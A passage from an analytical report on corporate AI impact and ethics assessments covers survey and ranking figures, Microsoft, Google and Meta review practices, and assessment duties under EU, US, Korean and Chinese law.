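| Stanford HAI | Nearly 500 business leaders in several regions, none in China | Which AI risks the organisation actively mitigates | Inaccuracy 71%; equity and fairness 22%; environmental impact 6% | A university institute and a consultancy |
| IAPP | People reporting on their organisation's AI governance | Whether the organisation is working on AI governance | 77% overall; over 85% of organisations using AI | A professional association and Credo AI, which sells AI governance software |
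| ISACA | More than 3,400 professionals in audit, governance, security, privacy and new technology | Whether the organisation has an AI policy | Formal and comprehensive 38%; limited 30%; none 25% | A professional association |
| PwC | 310 US business leaders | How far responsible AI has developed in the organisation | 61% at the two most advanced of four stages | A consultancy |

None of these figures measures how many companies run impact assessments. A company that has only held a couple of committee meetings can count as "working on AI governance", and an AI policy may only tell employees which chatbots they can use. PwC defines its most advanced stages as those where responsible AI is part of core operations and decisions, but respondents judged for themselves whether their company had reached them.

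The most useful figure in the table is the 22% of business leaders in McKinsey's survey who said their organisation was actively reducing risks to equity and fairness. The share is low even though they had little reason to understate their efforts. Only 30% considered the risk relevant. For job losses caused by AI, 16% considered the risk relevant and 11% said their organisation was acting on it. Both risks are central subjects for an ethics assessment, whereas companies have commercial reasons to care about inaccuracy whether or not they care about ethics.

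Small differences in wording can greatly change survey results. In McKinsey's survey, 11% of respondents said their organisation had no responsible AI policies, compared with 25% in ISACA's survey who reported no active AI policy of any kind. But McKinsey listed "Have not implemented RAI policies" among the answers to a question about the effects of such policies, and its percentages exclude anyone who chose no answer. The surveys also reached different people, and an IT auditor may know that a policy is missing when a senior manager assumes it exists.

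The scales for rating progress are also hard to compare. If PwC's four stages are scored from 1 to 4, its American respondents average about 2.8. North American organisations averaged 2.2 in McKinsey's survey, which also used a four-point scale. The surveys define their stages differently, so the gap is weak evidence about American companies, though it does show how much a self-rating depends on the labels.

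These organisations also have an interest in the subject, since consultancies and software vendors sell help with AI governance and professional associations train people to do it. That does not make their numbers wrong, and sellers could benefit from bad results as easily as from good ones. Bias is more likely to come from who takes part, because people who work on AI governance are more willing to answer questions about it.

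IAPP's *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report* cites an older survey by the association and the consultancy FTI, in which more than 40% of respondents said they used existing privacy assessments to manage AI risks. Companies commonly do this by adding questions about AI to their privacy paperwork, according to the IAPP's 2025 report. Some of those questions may be about ethics, but an outsider reading the company's annual report would see only a privacy assessment.

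The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's own report quotes a still higher figure, an outside finding that 67% of companies conduct formal risk assessments of models they obtain from third parties. The figure follows a sentence about the consultancy EY's analysis of S&P 500 companies, but the passage does not identify the respondents or define "formal". Even if the figure is accurate, it is weak evidence about ethics assessments, because a security questionnaire might count as a formal risk assessment.

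### What independent rankings find

Ranking organisations rely on published evidence rather than companies' self-ratings. In the two most relevant rankings, they look for human rights impact assessments, not ethics impact assessments.

*The 2025 RDR Index* (Ranking Digital Rights, 2025) scored 14 of the largest digital platforms on governance, free expression and privacy. In *User data fuels Big Tech's algorithms, and there's no opting out*, Ndiwalana writes that fewer than half appeared to conduct human rights impact assessments of their algorithmic systems. That is at most six companies, and the platforms in this group have far more money and face far more public scrutiny than the average company.

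The count also depends on what qualifies as an assessment. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all regularly assessed how government regulations and policies affect free expression and privacy. These human rights assessments do not establish whether the companies' own algorithms harm anyone. Only Alphabet disclosed any assessment of targeted advertising, and Ranking Digital Rights could not tell whether it was part of a systematic process.

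Microsoft's result shows how far disclosure can differ from practice. In 2025, the researchers found no disclosure that the company assessed discrimination risks in its algorithmic systems, and they gave it a lower score than in 2022. Yet Microsoft has its own impact assessment template. The researchers were right not to give credit without evidence, but their finding does not show that Microsoft had stopped assessing those risks.

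The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* applies a stricter test to a larger group. Of 200 major technology companies, 77 had published AI principles, and 41 of those included respect for human rights. None of the 200 showed that it had carried out comprehensive human rights impact assessments of the AI systems it developed, bought or used. Microsoft came closest, having commissioned an assessment of technologies licensed to law enforcement agencies.

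The World Benchmarking Alliance's *AI governance at a crossroads* (July 2026) found that none of the 200 companies had published a good assessment. Some of the companies said they did suitable assessments, but they rarely disclosed the scope, the groups affected, the AI functions covered or the results. The Alliance lets companies comment on its draft findings and point to further evidence, so a company with a good published assessment would have had a chance to say so.

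The World Benchmarking Alliance cites the German software company SAP as an example of good practice because it puts every AI project through a mandatory ethics assessment, with about 1,500 cases reviewed in recent years. SAP also rejects projects that fail to meet its ethical standards. A company with this process could still get no credit for a comprehensive human rights assessment in a test that counts only published evidence.

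The two rankings are not fully independent, because Ranking Digital Rights was part of the Alliance when it published the 2025 index. Their agreement that public evidence is scarce is therefore less convincing than it would be if the two organisations were unconnected.

### Why the figures are so far apart

The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found that 7% of companies disclosed a human rights assessment for AI, while the Alliance found 0%. Both relied on public documents, and the Alliance studied technology companies, which should do better than average. Much of the difference comes from how much proof each required. The Foundation accepted an explicit statement that a company ran such assessments, even a single sentence, whereas the Alliance wanted evidence that they were comprehensive.

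Companies don't have to prove their survey answers, and the questions usually cover more than ethics impact assessments, so the IAPP's 77% and the Foundation's 5% can both be accurate. Most organisations may be doing some work on AI governance while only a few carry out and disclose an assessment they call ethical. The difference between the two figures doesn't measure how many companies are hiding their assessments.

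Including utilities and property companies lowers the share of companies found to run ethics impact assessments, while leaving out small private companies probably raises it. Surveys of people who already work on AI governance probably produce higher figures than a random sample of companies would.

### Why the figures do not show a trend

Comparing different releases can suggest trends that never happened. The Foundation's project published results for an earlier sample of 1,000 companies in 13 sectors, which Fowler (2026) summarises in *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice*. In that sample, 48% of companies had an AI strategy or guidelines, compared with 43.7% in the larger sample of 2,972. This difference doesn't show that companies were abandoning their AI strategies, because the larger sample contains different companies.

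The earlier results on social effects are even harder to use. Fowler writes that 68% of companies with an AI strategy did not adequately assess the wider effects of their AI on society, while Context reports the 68% as a share of all companies. If Fowler is right, about 15% of the whole sample had both a strategy and an adequate assessment, but if Context is right, 32% of all companies considered the social effects. Neither figure is comparable to the later 5%, which is the share of companies that disclosed a named type of assessment.

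Stricter criteria can also make the number of companies running assessments appear to fall when it hasn't. In the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Digital CIC 2023 Progress Report* (2023), six companies showed evidence of considering AI in structured human rights assessments. The later count was zero, but the Alliance had tightened its criteria by then, so the six companies may not have stopped.

Ranking Digital Rights offers a slightly better comparison, because it found that fewer than half of its companies assessed their algorithmic systems in each of 2020, 2022 and 2025. The number could still have risen, for example from two companies to six, and the list of companies changed when Yahoo left and ByteDance joined.

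Repeated surveys suggest that AI policies are becoming more common. ISACA's figure for formal, comprehensive policies rose from 28% in 2025 to 38% in 2026, and the share of McKinsey's respondents reporting no responsible AI policies fell from 24% to 11% between 2024 and 2025. Different people may have answered each time, but the changes are large and consistent with each other. However, these figures cover only policies, and a company can adopt a policy without assessing any of its products.

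### What range the evidence supports

A reasonable estimate is that between 5% and 30% of large companies run ethics assessments on at least some of their AI. The lower end is based on what companies explicitly disclose, with some allowance for mistakes by the language model, and is much better supported than the upper end.

The upper end requires the generous assumption that every company that disclosed any AI impact assessment also asked ethical questions in it, which would make the rate 28%. Some companies do ask them, but probably not all, since Mantelero found that DPIAs usually neglect rights other than privacy. As a rough check, 22% of McKinsey's respondents reported acting on fairness risks, which a company that took ethics assessments seriously would usually do. Private assessments could push the true rate above 30%, but none of the surveys measures them.

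The share of companies whose assessments meet CEN's full definition is probably closer to 5% than to 30%. Disclosing an assessment is easy, and few companies publish enough to show that theirs led to any recommendations.

Plausibly, at least 28% of large companies run AI impact assessments of some kind. Among those that use AI heavily, the share could be more than half, particularly if a privacy form with a few added questions counts. The rate among companies that sell AI products is probably higher than in the economy as a whole, because technology companies disclose more assessments than most, but there are no reliable published figures for it.

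## Which products are assessed, and how often?

Coverage is the share of a company's AI products that it has assessed. A company that has assessed 10 of its 40 AI products has 25% coverage.

Few companies could calculate this, because few appear to keep a complete list of their AI. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found that only 2.7% of their 2,972 companies, or about 80, publicly reported a formal register of their AI models, though others may keep one privately. Financial companies make up 31% of those 80 and information technology companies 21%. Even so, only about 13% of the financial companies in the sample reported a register.

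To calculate coverage, a company needs both a register of models and a list of the products that use each one, including any AI it buys from suppliers. It needs both because one language model can power dozens of products, and a single product can use more than one model. The applicant-ranking program, for example, might use one model to read CVs and another to rank them.

To work out what share of its products it has assessed, a company has to decide what counts as a product. If it has assessed one of the 20 AI features in an office suite, its coverage is 5% when each feature counts as a product, but it could claim 100% by counting the suite as a single product.

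Coverage also depends on whether outdated assessments count. Suppose the company with 40 products has assessed 30 of them but has since made major changes to 12 of those 30. Its coverage is 75% if all 30 assessments count, but 45% if only the 18 up-to-date ones do.

Assessing more products is also not always better. A company that carefully assesses its hiring and lending tools but skips its spam filter may prevent more harm than one that fills out a two-page form for every product.

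### How Microsoft and Google choose what to review

Microsoft reviews generative AI before release and looks more closely at uses that could do serious harm. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, employees answer a few factual questions about a planned release, and an automated system uses the answers to determine which requirements apply. The company has added quality checks because a wrong answer could lead to a risky product getting too light a review.

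A product qualifies for a closer "Sensitive Use" review if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict or undermine human rights.

The ranking program would qualify under the first criterion. Microsoft also asks teams to consider "unsupported uses", according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a submission to a voluntary reporting scheme. Unsupported uses are foreseeable uses that Microsoft did not design or test the system for. Rejecting every applicant below tenth place could be one.

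Some products get the closer review because of what they can do. Copilot Cowork, for example, qualified because it is an AI agent that can act on a user's behalf, including by sending e-mails and managing calendars. Agents and similar systems accounted for more than 30% of Sensitive Use cases between July 2025 and June 2026. Nearly 30% of cases were custom systems for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were for healthcare and life sciences.

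Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* states that the company's reviews included every flagship model added to the Azure OpenAI Service, which gives customers access to OpenAI's models, and every release of Phi, Microsoft's own family of small models. This claim is more useful than a large total because an outsider can list the models it refers to. It does not extend to the products that customers build with these models.

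Google writes in its *Progress Report* (2026) that its AI launches "undergo expert reviews", with separate processes for models and applications. Taken literally, this means that Google reviews every AI launch. But Google doesn't give the number of launches or define "launch" with this claim, so a reader can't tell whether a new AI feature in an existing product would count.

### What triggers a second review

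Microsoft's examples suggest that a new capability or version can trigger another review. In one Microsoft case study, a team went through Sensitive Use review for capabilities such as memory, which lets an AI system retain information about users. Adding memory may make a previously harmless tool intrusive.

Microsoft also retested its image generator when it developed a second version. MAI-Image-2 used the same basic safeguards as MAI-Image-1, but staff still checked more than 2,000 of its images by hand. Teams then added safeguards for each product that would offer the model, such as Bing Image Creator.

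New users can be as important a reason for an assessment as new software. Google introduces models and products gradually around the world to allow time for safety work on different languages and regions. Microsoft first offered Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, only to selected US adults, because that was the population it had studied before release. Offering it to teenagers, or in a country with a different health system, would require new research.

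Both companies monitor how their products behave after release. Google's sources include user feedback, usage logs and social media. A company that reassessed only after software updates would miss cases like the job-prospects system that became unusable during the pandemic.

### Published counts of reviews

Several companies publish large counts, but none of those below includes the total needed to calculate coverage. Meta (2026) reports the highest count, at tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. The World Benchmarking Alliance cited the SAP figure as good practice.

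| Company | Published count | Missing total |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews, July 2025 to June 2026 | Generative AI products and features released in that period |
| Microsoft | More than 450 Sensitive Use reviews in the same period | Products that met the criteria, including any that staff failed to submit |
| Google | More than 350 exercises by one red team in 2025 | AI launches in 2025, and how many of them the team tested |
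| Meta | Tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year | Product changes in a year, and how many involved AI |
| SAP | About 1,500 ethics cases in recent years | AI projects started in those years |

It is unclear what Microsoft's figure of 2,500 refers to, because Microsoft describes the items in different parts of the same document as "cases" submitted for guidance, "releases" and "features or products". A product with ten new features could count once or ten times, and a team might submit a case and never release anything.

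The number of Sensitive Use submissions at Microsoft has grown quickly. The company has processed more than 1,900 since 2019, nearly a quarter of them in the latest year. Microsoft may be catching a larger share of its risky products, or it may be building more of them.

The counts also combine reviews of very different depth. Members of the public and more than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries helped to evaluate Copilot Health. The key risks for Copilot Cowork were manipulation by attackers, harmful content and inaccuracy, which mostly concern whether the software works safely for its user. An ethics assessor would also ask about any colleagues whose work Cowork might take over. Microsoft did make Cowork refuse to evaluate individual employees' performance, which protects some people who never chose to use it.

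### What developers publish about their models

Published evaluations also show what developers have examined. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reviewed 186 reports that developers issued when releasing a model and 248 later sources, mostly from outside groups. They also interviewed ten people who worked for model developers.

The researchers scored the reporting on each of seven subjects from 0 to 3: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

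| Score | What the source contains |
|---:|---|
| 0 | No evaluation |
| 1 | A vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias |
| 2 | Concrete results, but little explanation of the method |
| 3 | Enough detail for a reader to understand the evaluation and its context |

Developers' own reporting averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for outside evaluators. Reports that companies issued at release averaged 0.56. Among well-known developers, Google averaged 1.30, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. Only about 15 of the 186 release reports mentioned the working conditions of data labellers or moderators.

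The gap between developers and outsiders probably exaggerates how much more careful the outsiders are. The researchers searched for outside evaluations by subject, so they mostly found groups that had chosen to study that subject. A developer that published nothing about bias scored 0, whereas a university that had never studied bias wouldn't appear.

Reuel and colleagues also found that reporting had declined, especially on environmental costs and bias. The evidence is strongest for environmental costs, where the average score in release reports fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the same quarter of 2025. The trend for bias is less clear, because the average dropped to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the third, its highest level since early 2023. That quarter included only 11 models, so a few detailed reports could explain the rise.

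The interviews suggest that some of the silence is deliberate. One interviewee from a for-profit developer said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us", and that the company played down bias because of the political climate. Ten interviews can't establish how common this attitude is, but the account is more credible because it reflects badly on the interviewee's own industry.

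A published evaluation of a model does not prove that anyone assessed the products that use it. For example, a language model could score 3 for its bias report and still be used in a ranking program that nobody has assessed. The researchers left products out because evaluating one requires knowing the setting it is used in, and a model's developer often doesn't.

The researchers recorded how much detail a developer gave but did not judge the quality of its tests, so a high score doesn't show that the evaluation was sound. As with other disclosures, a developer with a low score may have done work it didn't report.

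### Meta's plan to automate most reviews

A company can assess more of its products at low cost by automating the reviews. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported for the US broadcaster NPR that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments. They based this on internal documents and interviews with current and former employees.

Under the old system, people did almost all of Meta's privacy and integrity reviews ("integrity" includes matters such as violent content and falsehoods). A product team could not send an update to billions of users until the reviewers approved it. Under the new system, the team fills out a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision that lists the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team itself then confirms that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, including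 those that involve new risks or whose teams ask for more feedback.

Meta said it wanted to simplify decisions and was automating only low-risk ones, while human experts handled "novel and complex issues". It also said it was auditing the automated decisions. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, said a company can't be both fast and careful at this scale without more AI, but she wanted people to check the results.

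Some of the documents showed that Meta was considering automation for AI safety and risks to young people, which is hard to reconcile with its assurance about low-risk decisions. Many changes in those areas may be trivial, but someone has to identify the significant ones.

Current and former staff objected that the new system gave this job to the wrong people. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger added that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks. Another former employee called the plan almost self-defeating, saying that outsiders who scrutinize Meta's launches regularly find problems the company should have taken more seriously.

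In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, and Michel Protti, its chief privacy and compliance officer for products, explained that technology could now handle routine work, according to *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025). The company reportedly cut more than 100 people (Radical Compliance, *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*). Both accounts draw on reporting by Business Insider.

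In March 2026 Meta described the new system publicly. Experts had often spent hours gathering information and filling in standard forms before a review could start, and Meta wrote that AI could now complete key documents in advance. The company also said that AI helped it find risks earlier and apply safeguards more consistently, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Deploys AI to Accelerate and Enhance Risk Review During Product Development*. Consistency is an advantage because two reviewers may treat the same feature differently, but software that overlooks a type of harm will do so repeatedly.

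### What automation does to coverage and depth

Automation should increase coverage. A questionnaire with an instant answer takes so little time that a company could require one for every change, including small ones that human reviewers would not have time to examine.

Meta's experience with computer code shows the appeal of automating low-risk reviews. AI tools had helped its programmers produce code faster than their colleagues could review it. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) describes a system that checks code changes and approves those it considers low-risk. The system has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put more than 331,000 of them into use. The changes it reviewed caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes.

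That result is limited evidence about ethics reviews. The system selects changes that are unlikely to cause trouble, which partly explains the low incident rate. Faulty code also tends to be easy to notice, because something breaks and an engineer reverses the change. But nothing visibly breaks if the ranking program puts a good applicant in four-hundredth place.

Automation is therefore more likely to make assessments shallower than to leave products unassessed. An automated review depends on the product team's answers and on the risks the review's designers thought to include. The ranking program's developer could truthfully answer that the software doesn't use applicants' sex or age, receive approval within seconds, and never learn that the software penalises career breaks. A human reviewer might miss this too, but could ask questions that aren't on the form.

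Audits can catch some of these mistakes, depending on how many decisions the auditors check. Suppose software approves 9,000 product changes in a year and misses a serious risk in 90 of them. Auditors who checked a random 5% would review 450 changes, including, on average, four or five of the 90. They might not recognise the risks in those changes, and the products might already have launched.

A company that automates its reviews should publish two coverage rates, one counting all reviews and one counting only those in which a person examined the product. If Meta reviewed every product change and automated 90% of the reviews, the first rate would be 100% and the second could be as low as 10%.

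## Do legal duties make companies run assessments?

Legal duties make some companies run assessments, but the assessments usually cover a narrower subject than ethics. Of the laws below, only China's require companies to put AI work through a general ethics review.

| Law | Who must assess | What they must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 35 | Organisations that decide why and how to use personal data | A DPIA before high-risk processing | In force since May 2018 |
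| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Certain deployers of high-risk AI | A fundamental rights impact assessment before first use | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| California privacy regulations | Businesses whose use of personal information poses a significant privacy risk | A privacy risk assessment | In force since 1 January 2026, with a later deadline for existing activities |
| Colorado AI Act of 2024 | Nobody | The act would have required annual impact assessments | Repealed in May 2026, before it took effect |
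| South Korea's AI Basic Act, Article 35 | Companies offering products or services that use "high-impact" AI | Make an effort to assess effects on fundamental rights | In force since 22 January 2026 |
| China's ethics review measures | Organisations doing AI research or development that may pose ethical risks | An ethics review by a committee or an outside centre | General rules since December 2023, AI rules since April 2026 |

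US state laws on frontier developers, including those in California and New York, concern severe safety risks and not general ethics.

### Privacy law in Europe and California

The GDPR applies to the most companies. It requires data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) for processing that is likely to pose a high risk, as Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra explain in *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026). The organisation that decides why and how to use the data must carry out the assessment. For the applicant-ranking program, that is normally the employer. A developer that only handles CVs on the employer's instructions must help with the assessment but need not do its own. If the developer also uses the CVs to train the program's next version, it may need its own DPIA.

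If a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) shows that a high risk would remain despite the safeguards, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data. This acts as a partial check before release, although the organisation itself judges whether the remaining risk is high enough to require consultation.

California's regulations require businesses to assess privacy risks before they begin certain activities, including selling personal information and using automated technology for significant decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. Businesses have until 31 December 2027 to assess activities that were already under way when the rules took effect. The rules also cover using personal information to train such technology, so they can apply to developers as well as employers.

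An employer may still avoid the hiring part of the duty by arguing that its recruiters review every ranking, because automated technology counts only if it replaces human decision-making or comes close to doing so. By April 2028, businesses must tell the state's privacy agency how many assessments they have done for each kind of activity. Those figures should be much better than anything companies now disclose, but they will count privacy assessments rather than ethics assessments.

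### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

The fundamental rights impact assessment was due to become compulsory on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and moved the date to 2 December 2027. The regulation delays the whole part of the AI Act that contains this duty, which the European Commission's *Article 27* page lists under Chapter III, Section 3. Lawmakers gave late technical standards and missing national authorities as the main reasons.

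Even in 2028, most companies will have no duty to run a fundamental rights impact assessment. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, the duty applies only to public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers of systems that judge people's creditworthiness or that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* lists education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as areas where private companies may provide public services.

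Here is how the article would apply to five organisations involved with the ranking program:

| Organisation | Must it do an Article 27 assessment of the program? |
|---|---|
| A public hospital hiring nurses | Yes |
| A private hospital hiring nurses | Probably, if it provides a public service |
| A bank hiring cashiers | No, because its duty covers credit scoring and not recruitment |
| A supermarket hiring cashiers | No |
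| The developer selling to all four | No |

The AI Act treats software that ranks job applicants as high-risk, so from December 2027 its developer must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. That work could uncover some of the same harms as an impact assessment. But Article 27 doesn't require the supermarket to assess the ranking's effects, even though the supermarket knows how its recruiters will use it.

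Older systems get a further exemption. If a developer lawfully put a system on the market before the new date, the high-risk rules apply only after a significant change to its design. According to the regulation's introduction, selling one unit before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same model. A private hospital could therefore start using an unchanged ranking program in 2029 and apparently not have to run an assessment. For systems intended for public authorities, developers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

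This gives developers a reason to launch early and leave the design unchanged. ECNL's *AI Omnibus*, a European civil-society group's criticism of the delay, warns that providers will probably rush non-compliant systems to market. To keep its exemption, a developer might also put off a redesign that would make the program fairer.

The regulation also makes the assessment easier to complete. The EU's AI Office must produce a questionnaire with an automated tool, and a deployer may now copy relevant parts of its DPIA into the fundamental rights assessment or refer to them. Reusing the DPIA removes duplication, but if it overlooked rights other than privacy, a deployer that relies heavily on it could overlook them again.

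Penalties are uncertain too. The AI Act sets maximum fines for breaching many of its duties, but not for breaching Article 27, so the consequences of skipping an assessment will depend on national law.

### Colorado and South Korea

Colorado nearly had the broadest assessment duty in the United States. Its 2024 act would have required annual impact assessments from 30 June 2026, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May 2026, the Senate approved it 34 to 1 in its final vote, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May.

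Colorado's new law does not require companies to assess their systems. From 1 January 2027, developers must tell deployers what an automated decision-making system is for, what categories of data they trained it on and what its known limitations are, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Deployers must tell people when they use such a system in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. If the result is bad for someone, the deployer must explain in plain language within 30 days what part the technology played. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision. A legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay the start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

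The applicant with the five-year gap might well prefer these rights to an assessment she would never see, because they give her an explanation and a second chance at the job. But she has to ask for that second chance after a rejection, and one successful request would not show that the program ranks people like her near the bottom at most employers. An assessment before release could show this, and the developer could then correct the program for everyone.

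Under South Korea's act, companies offering products or services that use high-impact AI must "endeavour" to assess the effects on fundamental rights in advance, but they are not strictly required to complete an assessment. High-impact AI includes systems used in hiring and loan decisions. Government bodies must give priority to assessed products when they buy. For a developer that sells to the state, the prospect of a contract may be a stronger incentive than the legal duty.

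### China's company ethics committees

China's general rules for ethics review across science and technology are the Ministry of Science and Technology's trial measures, *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023). Under Article 4, an organisation working in life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee if its research involves ethically sensitive areas. Lawyers at the firm Han Kun warned companies that they might need their own committees once the measures took effect in December 2023 (顾, 尤 and colleagues, 2023, *企业或需自设伦理委员会*).

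In April 2026, ten Chinese agencies issued more detailed measures for AI. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) contains an unofficial translation and a summary, which states that all companies developing AI must establish committees. The translated text has a narrower requirement, in line with Article 4 of the 2023 rules, which applies to sensitive areas. It also lets an organisation without a committee hire an outside service centre. AI work that may pose ethical risks needs a review whether or not the organisation has a committee.

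The person in charge of a project applies with a technical plan, an assessment of the ethical risks and a plan for controlling them. The committee must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. The company has to provide staff, premises and money, and ensure that the committee can work independently. At least five members must attend a full review. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, require changes or refuse it.

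Two members can review a low-risk project. If either has doubts, or they disagree, the project goes to the full procedure.

Committees consider whether a project has social value, whether its benefits justify its risks, and whether its data or algorithms could discriminate. A committee reviewing the ranking program could therefore ask whether anyone should build it. After approving a project, the committee must normally review it again within 12 months and can suspend or end it. As written, this is a stronger check than anything in the European or American laws above.

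Three types of project also need a second review by experts whom the government organises:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- systems that can influence public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk.

The ranking program probably fits none of these. A company can also skip the second review if it already registers the system, or seeks approval for it, under other AI rules that include ethical requirements. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), an official explanation of the measures, presents this exemption as a way to reduce the burden on companies. The exemption could cover many chatbots and recommendation algorithms, because China already has registration rules for both.

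The measures apply to research, development and similar activities, so a supermarket that only bought a finished hiring program might not need a review. They also create no penalties of their own, so authorities must use existing laws on matters such as cybersecurity and data protection, according to SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026), a summary for European readers. It may be hard to punish a company under a data law for a careless judgement about social value.

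Companies in China must register their committees and submit annual reports, so officials should be able to count the committees. But the industry ministry is still working out how the reviews should be carried out, and began a pilot programme in selected regions in May 2026 to do so, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

### New York City's hiring-audit law

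New York City provides some of the most direct evidence on whether companies obey this kind of law. Since July 2023, employers there that use certain automated hiring tools have had to have those tools independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify applicants.

This kind of audit is much narrower than an ethics assessment. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If the ranking program shortlisted 10% of men and 7% of women, women's "impact ratio" would be 0.7. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could publish the 0.7 and keep using the program.

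For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

The 95% of employers that published nothing may not all have broken the law. Some may not have used automated hiring tools, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. The city's rules apply only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer could decide that the tool's ranking was one consideration among several and publish nothing. An outsider would find nothing published in each case and couldn't tell the cases apart, which the researchers call "null compliance".

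The same freedom may explain why nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. An employer that received a bad result had a strong incentive to stop using the tool or to decide that the law didn't apply. Only the first response would be a success for the law, and the published audits can't show which happened.

A later review by the New York State Comptroller suggests that weak enforcement was part of the problem. The city's consumer and worker protection department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. Complaints were a poor way to find violations, because applicants who never receive a notice have little reason to suspect that a program ranked them.

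Other laws should require companies that exempt themselves to leave a record. EU law is better in one respect, because a provider that considers a listed system not to be high-risk must document its reasons before selling it and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask to see the reasons.

### What legal duties add and what they displace

Companies disclose DPIAs more than three times as often as ethical assessments, according to the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO. Legal duties could explain the difference, but so could other factors. Many companies had privacy staff and forms before the GDPR. Environmental assessments are also more common than ethical ones, although none of the AI laws above requires them. A better test would follow companies before and after a duty began and compare them with similar companies it didn't cover.

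A law may influence companies before it applies. About 13% of the companies in the same study said they aligned their AI strategy with a formal governance framework, and 53% of those, or roughly 205 companies, named the EU AI Act. Most of the act's duties had not taken effect at the time. But naming a law in a strategy is easy, and few of these companies will ever have to carry out an Article 27 assessment.

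There is better evidence that a regulator can make a particular company improve an assessment. In October 2023, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office issued a preliminary enforcement notice to Snap, the company behind Snapchat, over its AI chatbot. The regulator provisionally concluded that Snap had not adequately assessed the privacy risks, particularly to children. Snap revised its assessment, and the regulator accepted it in May 2024. The chatbot was available to users throughout, and the improved assessment came well after its launch.

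A legal duty arguably helps the people who do assessments. A manager who has refused to fund an ethics review may find the money when a missing data protection impact assessment (DPIA) could lead to a fine. The duty also creates records that a regulator or court can use to find out what the company knew. But employees may write less candidly if they expect a lawyer to read the assessment.

Critics say legal duties reward finished paperwork. A regulator can easily check whether a form exists, but needs time and expertise to judge whether the answers are any good. Wairimu and colleagues report concern among privacy professionals about "assessment fatigue", and note that earlier studies of privacy assessments in practice often contradict one another.

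Legally required questionnaires can also take time away from questions the law doesn't cover. Suppose the ranking program's developer allows ten working days for assessment and the compulsory forms take nine. The team then has one day to consider whether software should rank applicants at all, and may decide that legal approval is enough to settle the question.

A narrow compulsory assessment could weaken scrutiny at a company that already puts every AI project through an ethics review, as SAP does, if it replaces that review. Most companies disclose no such review, so for many of them the compulsory assessment probably replaces very little. The case for requiring assessments is therefore strongest for companies that would do nothing voluntarily, provided that someone checks their work.

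### Certification under ISO/IEC 42001

Article 27 covers only some deployers, but any developer or deployer can voluntarily adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that requires impact assessments, and seek certification. An outside certification body checks the organisation's processes, normally with a visit every year and a full renewal every three years. A customer such as the supermarket could make certification a condition of buying the ranking program.

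A certificate covers only the activities that the company chooses to include. When Amazon Web Services announced its certification in November 2024, it named four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. Buyers of other Amazon products could not rely on that certificate.

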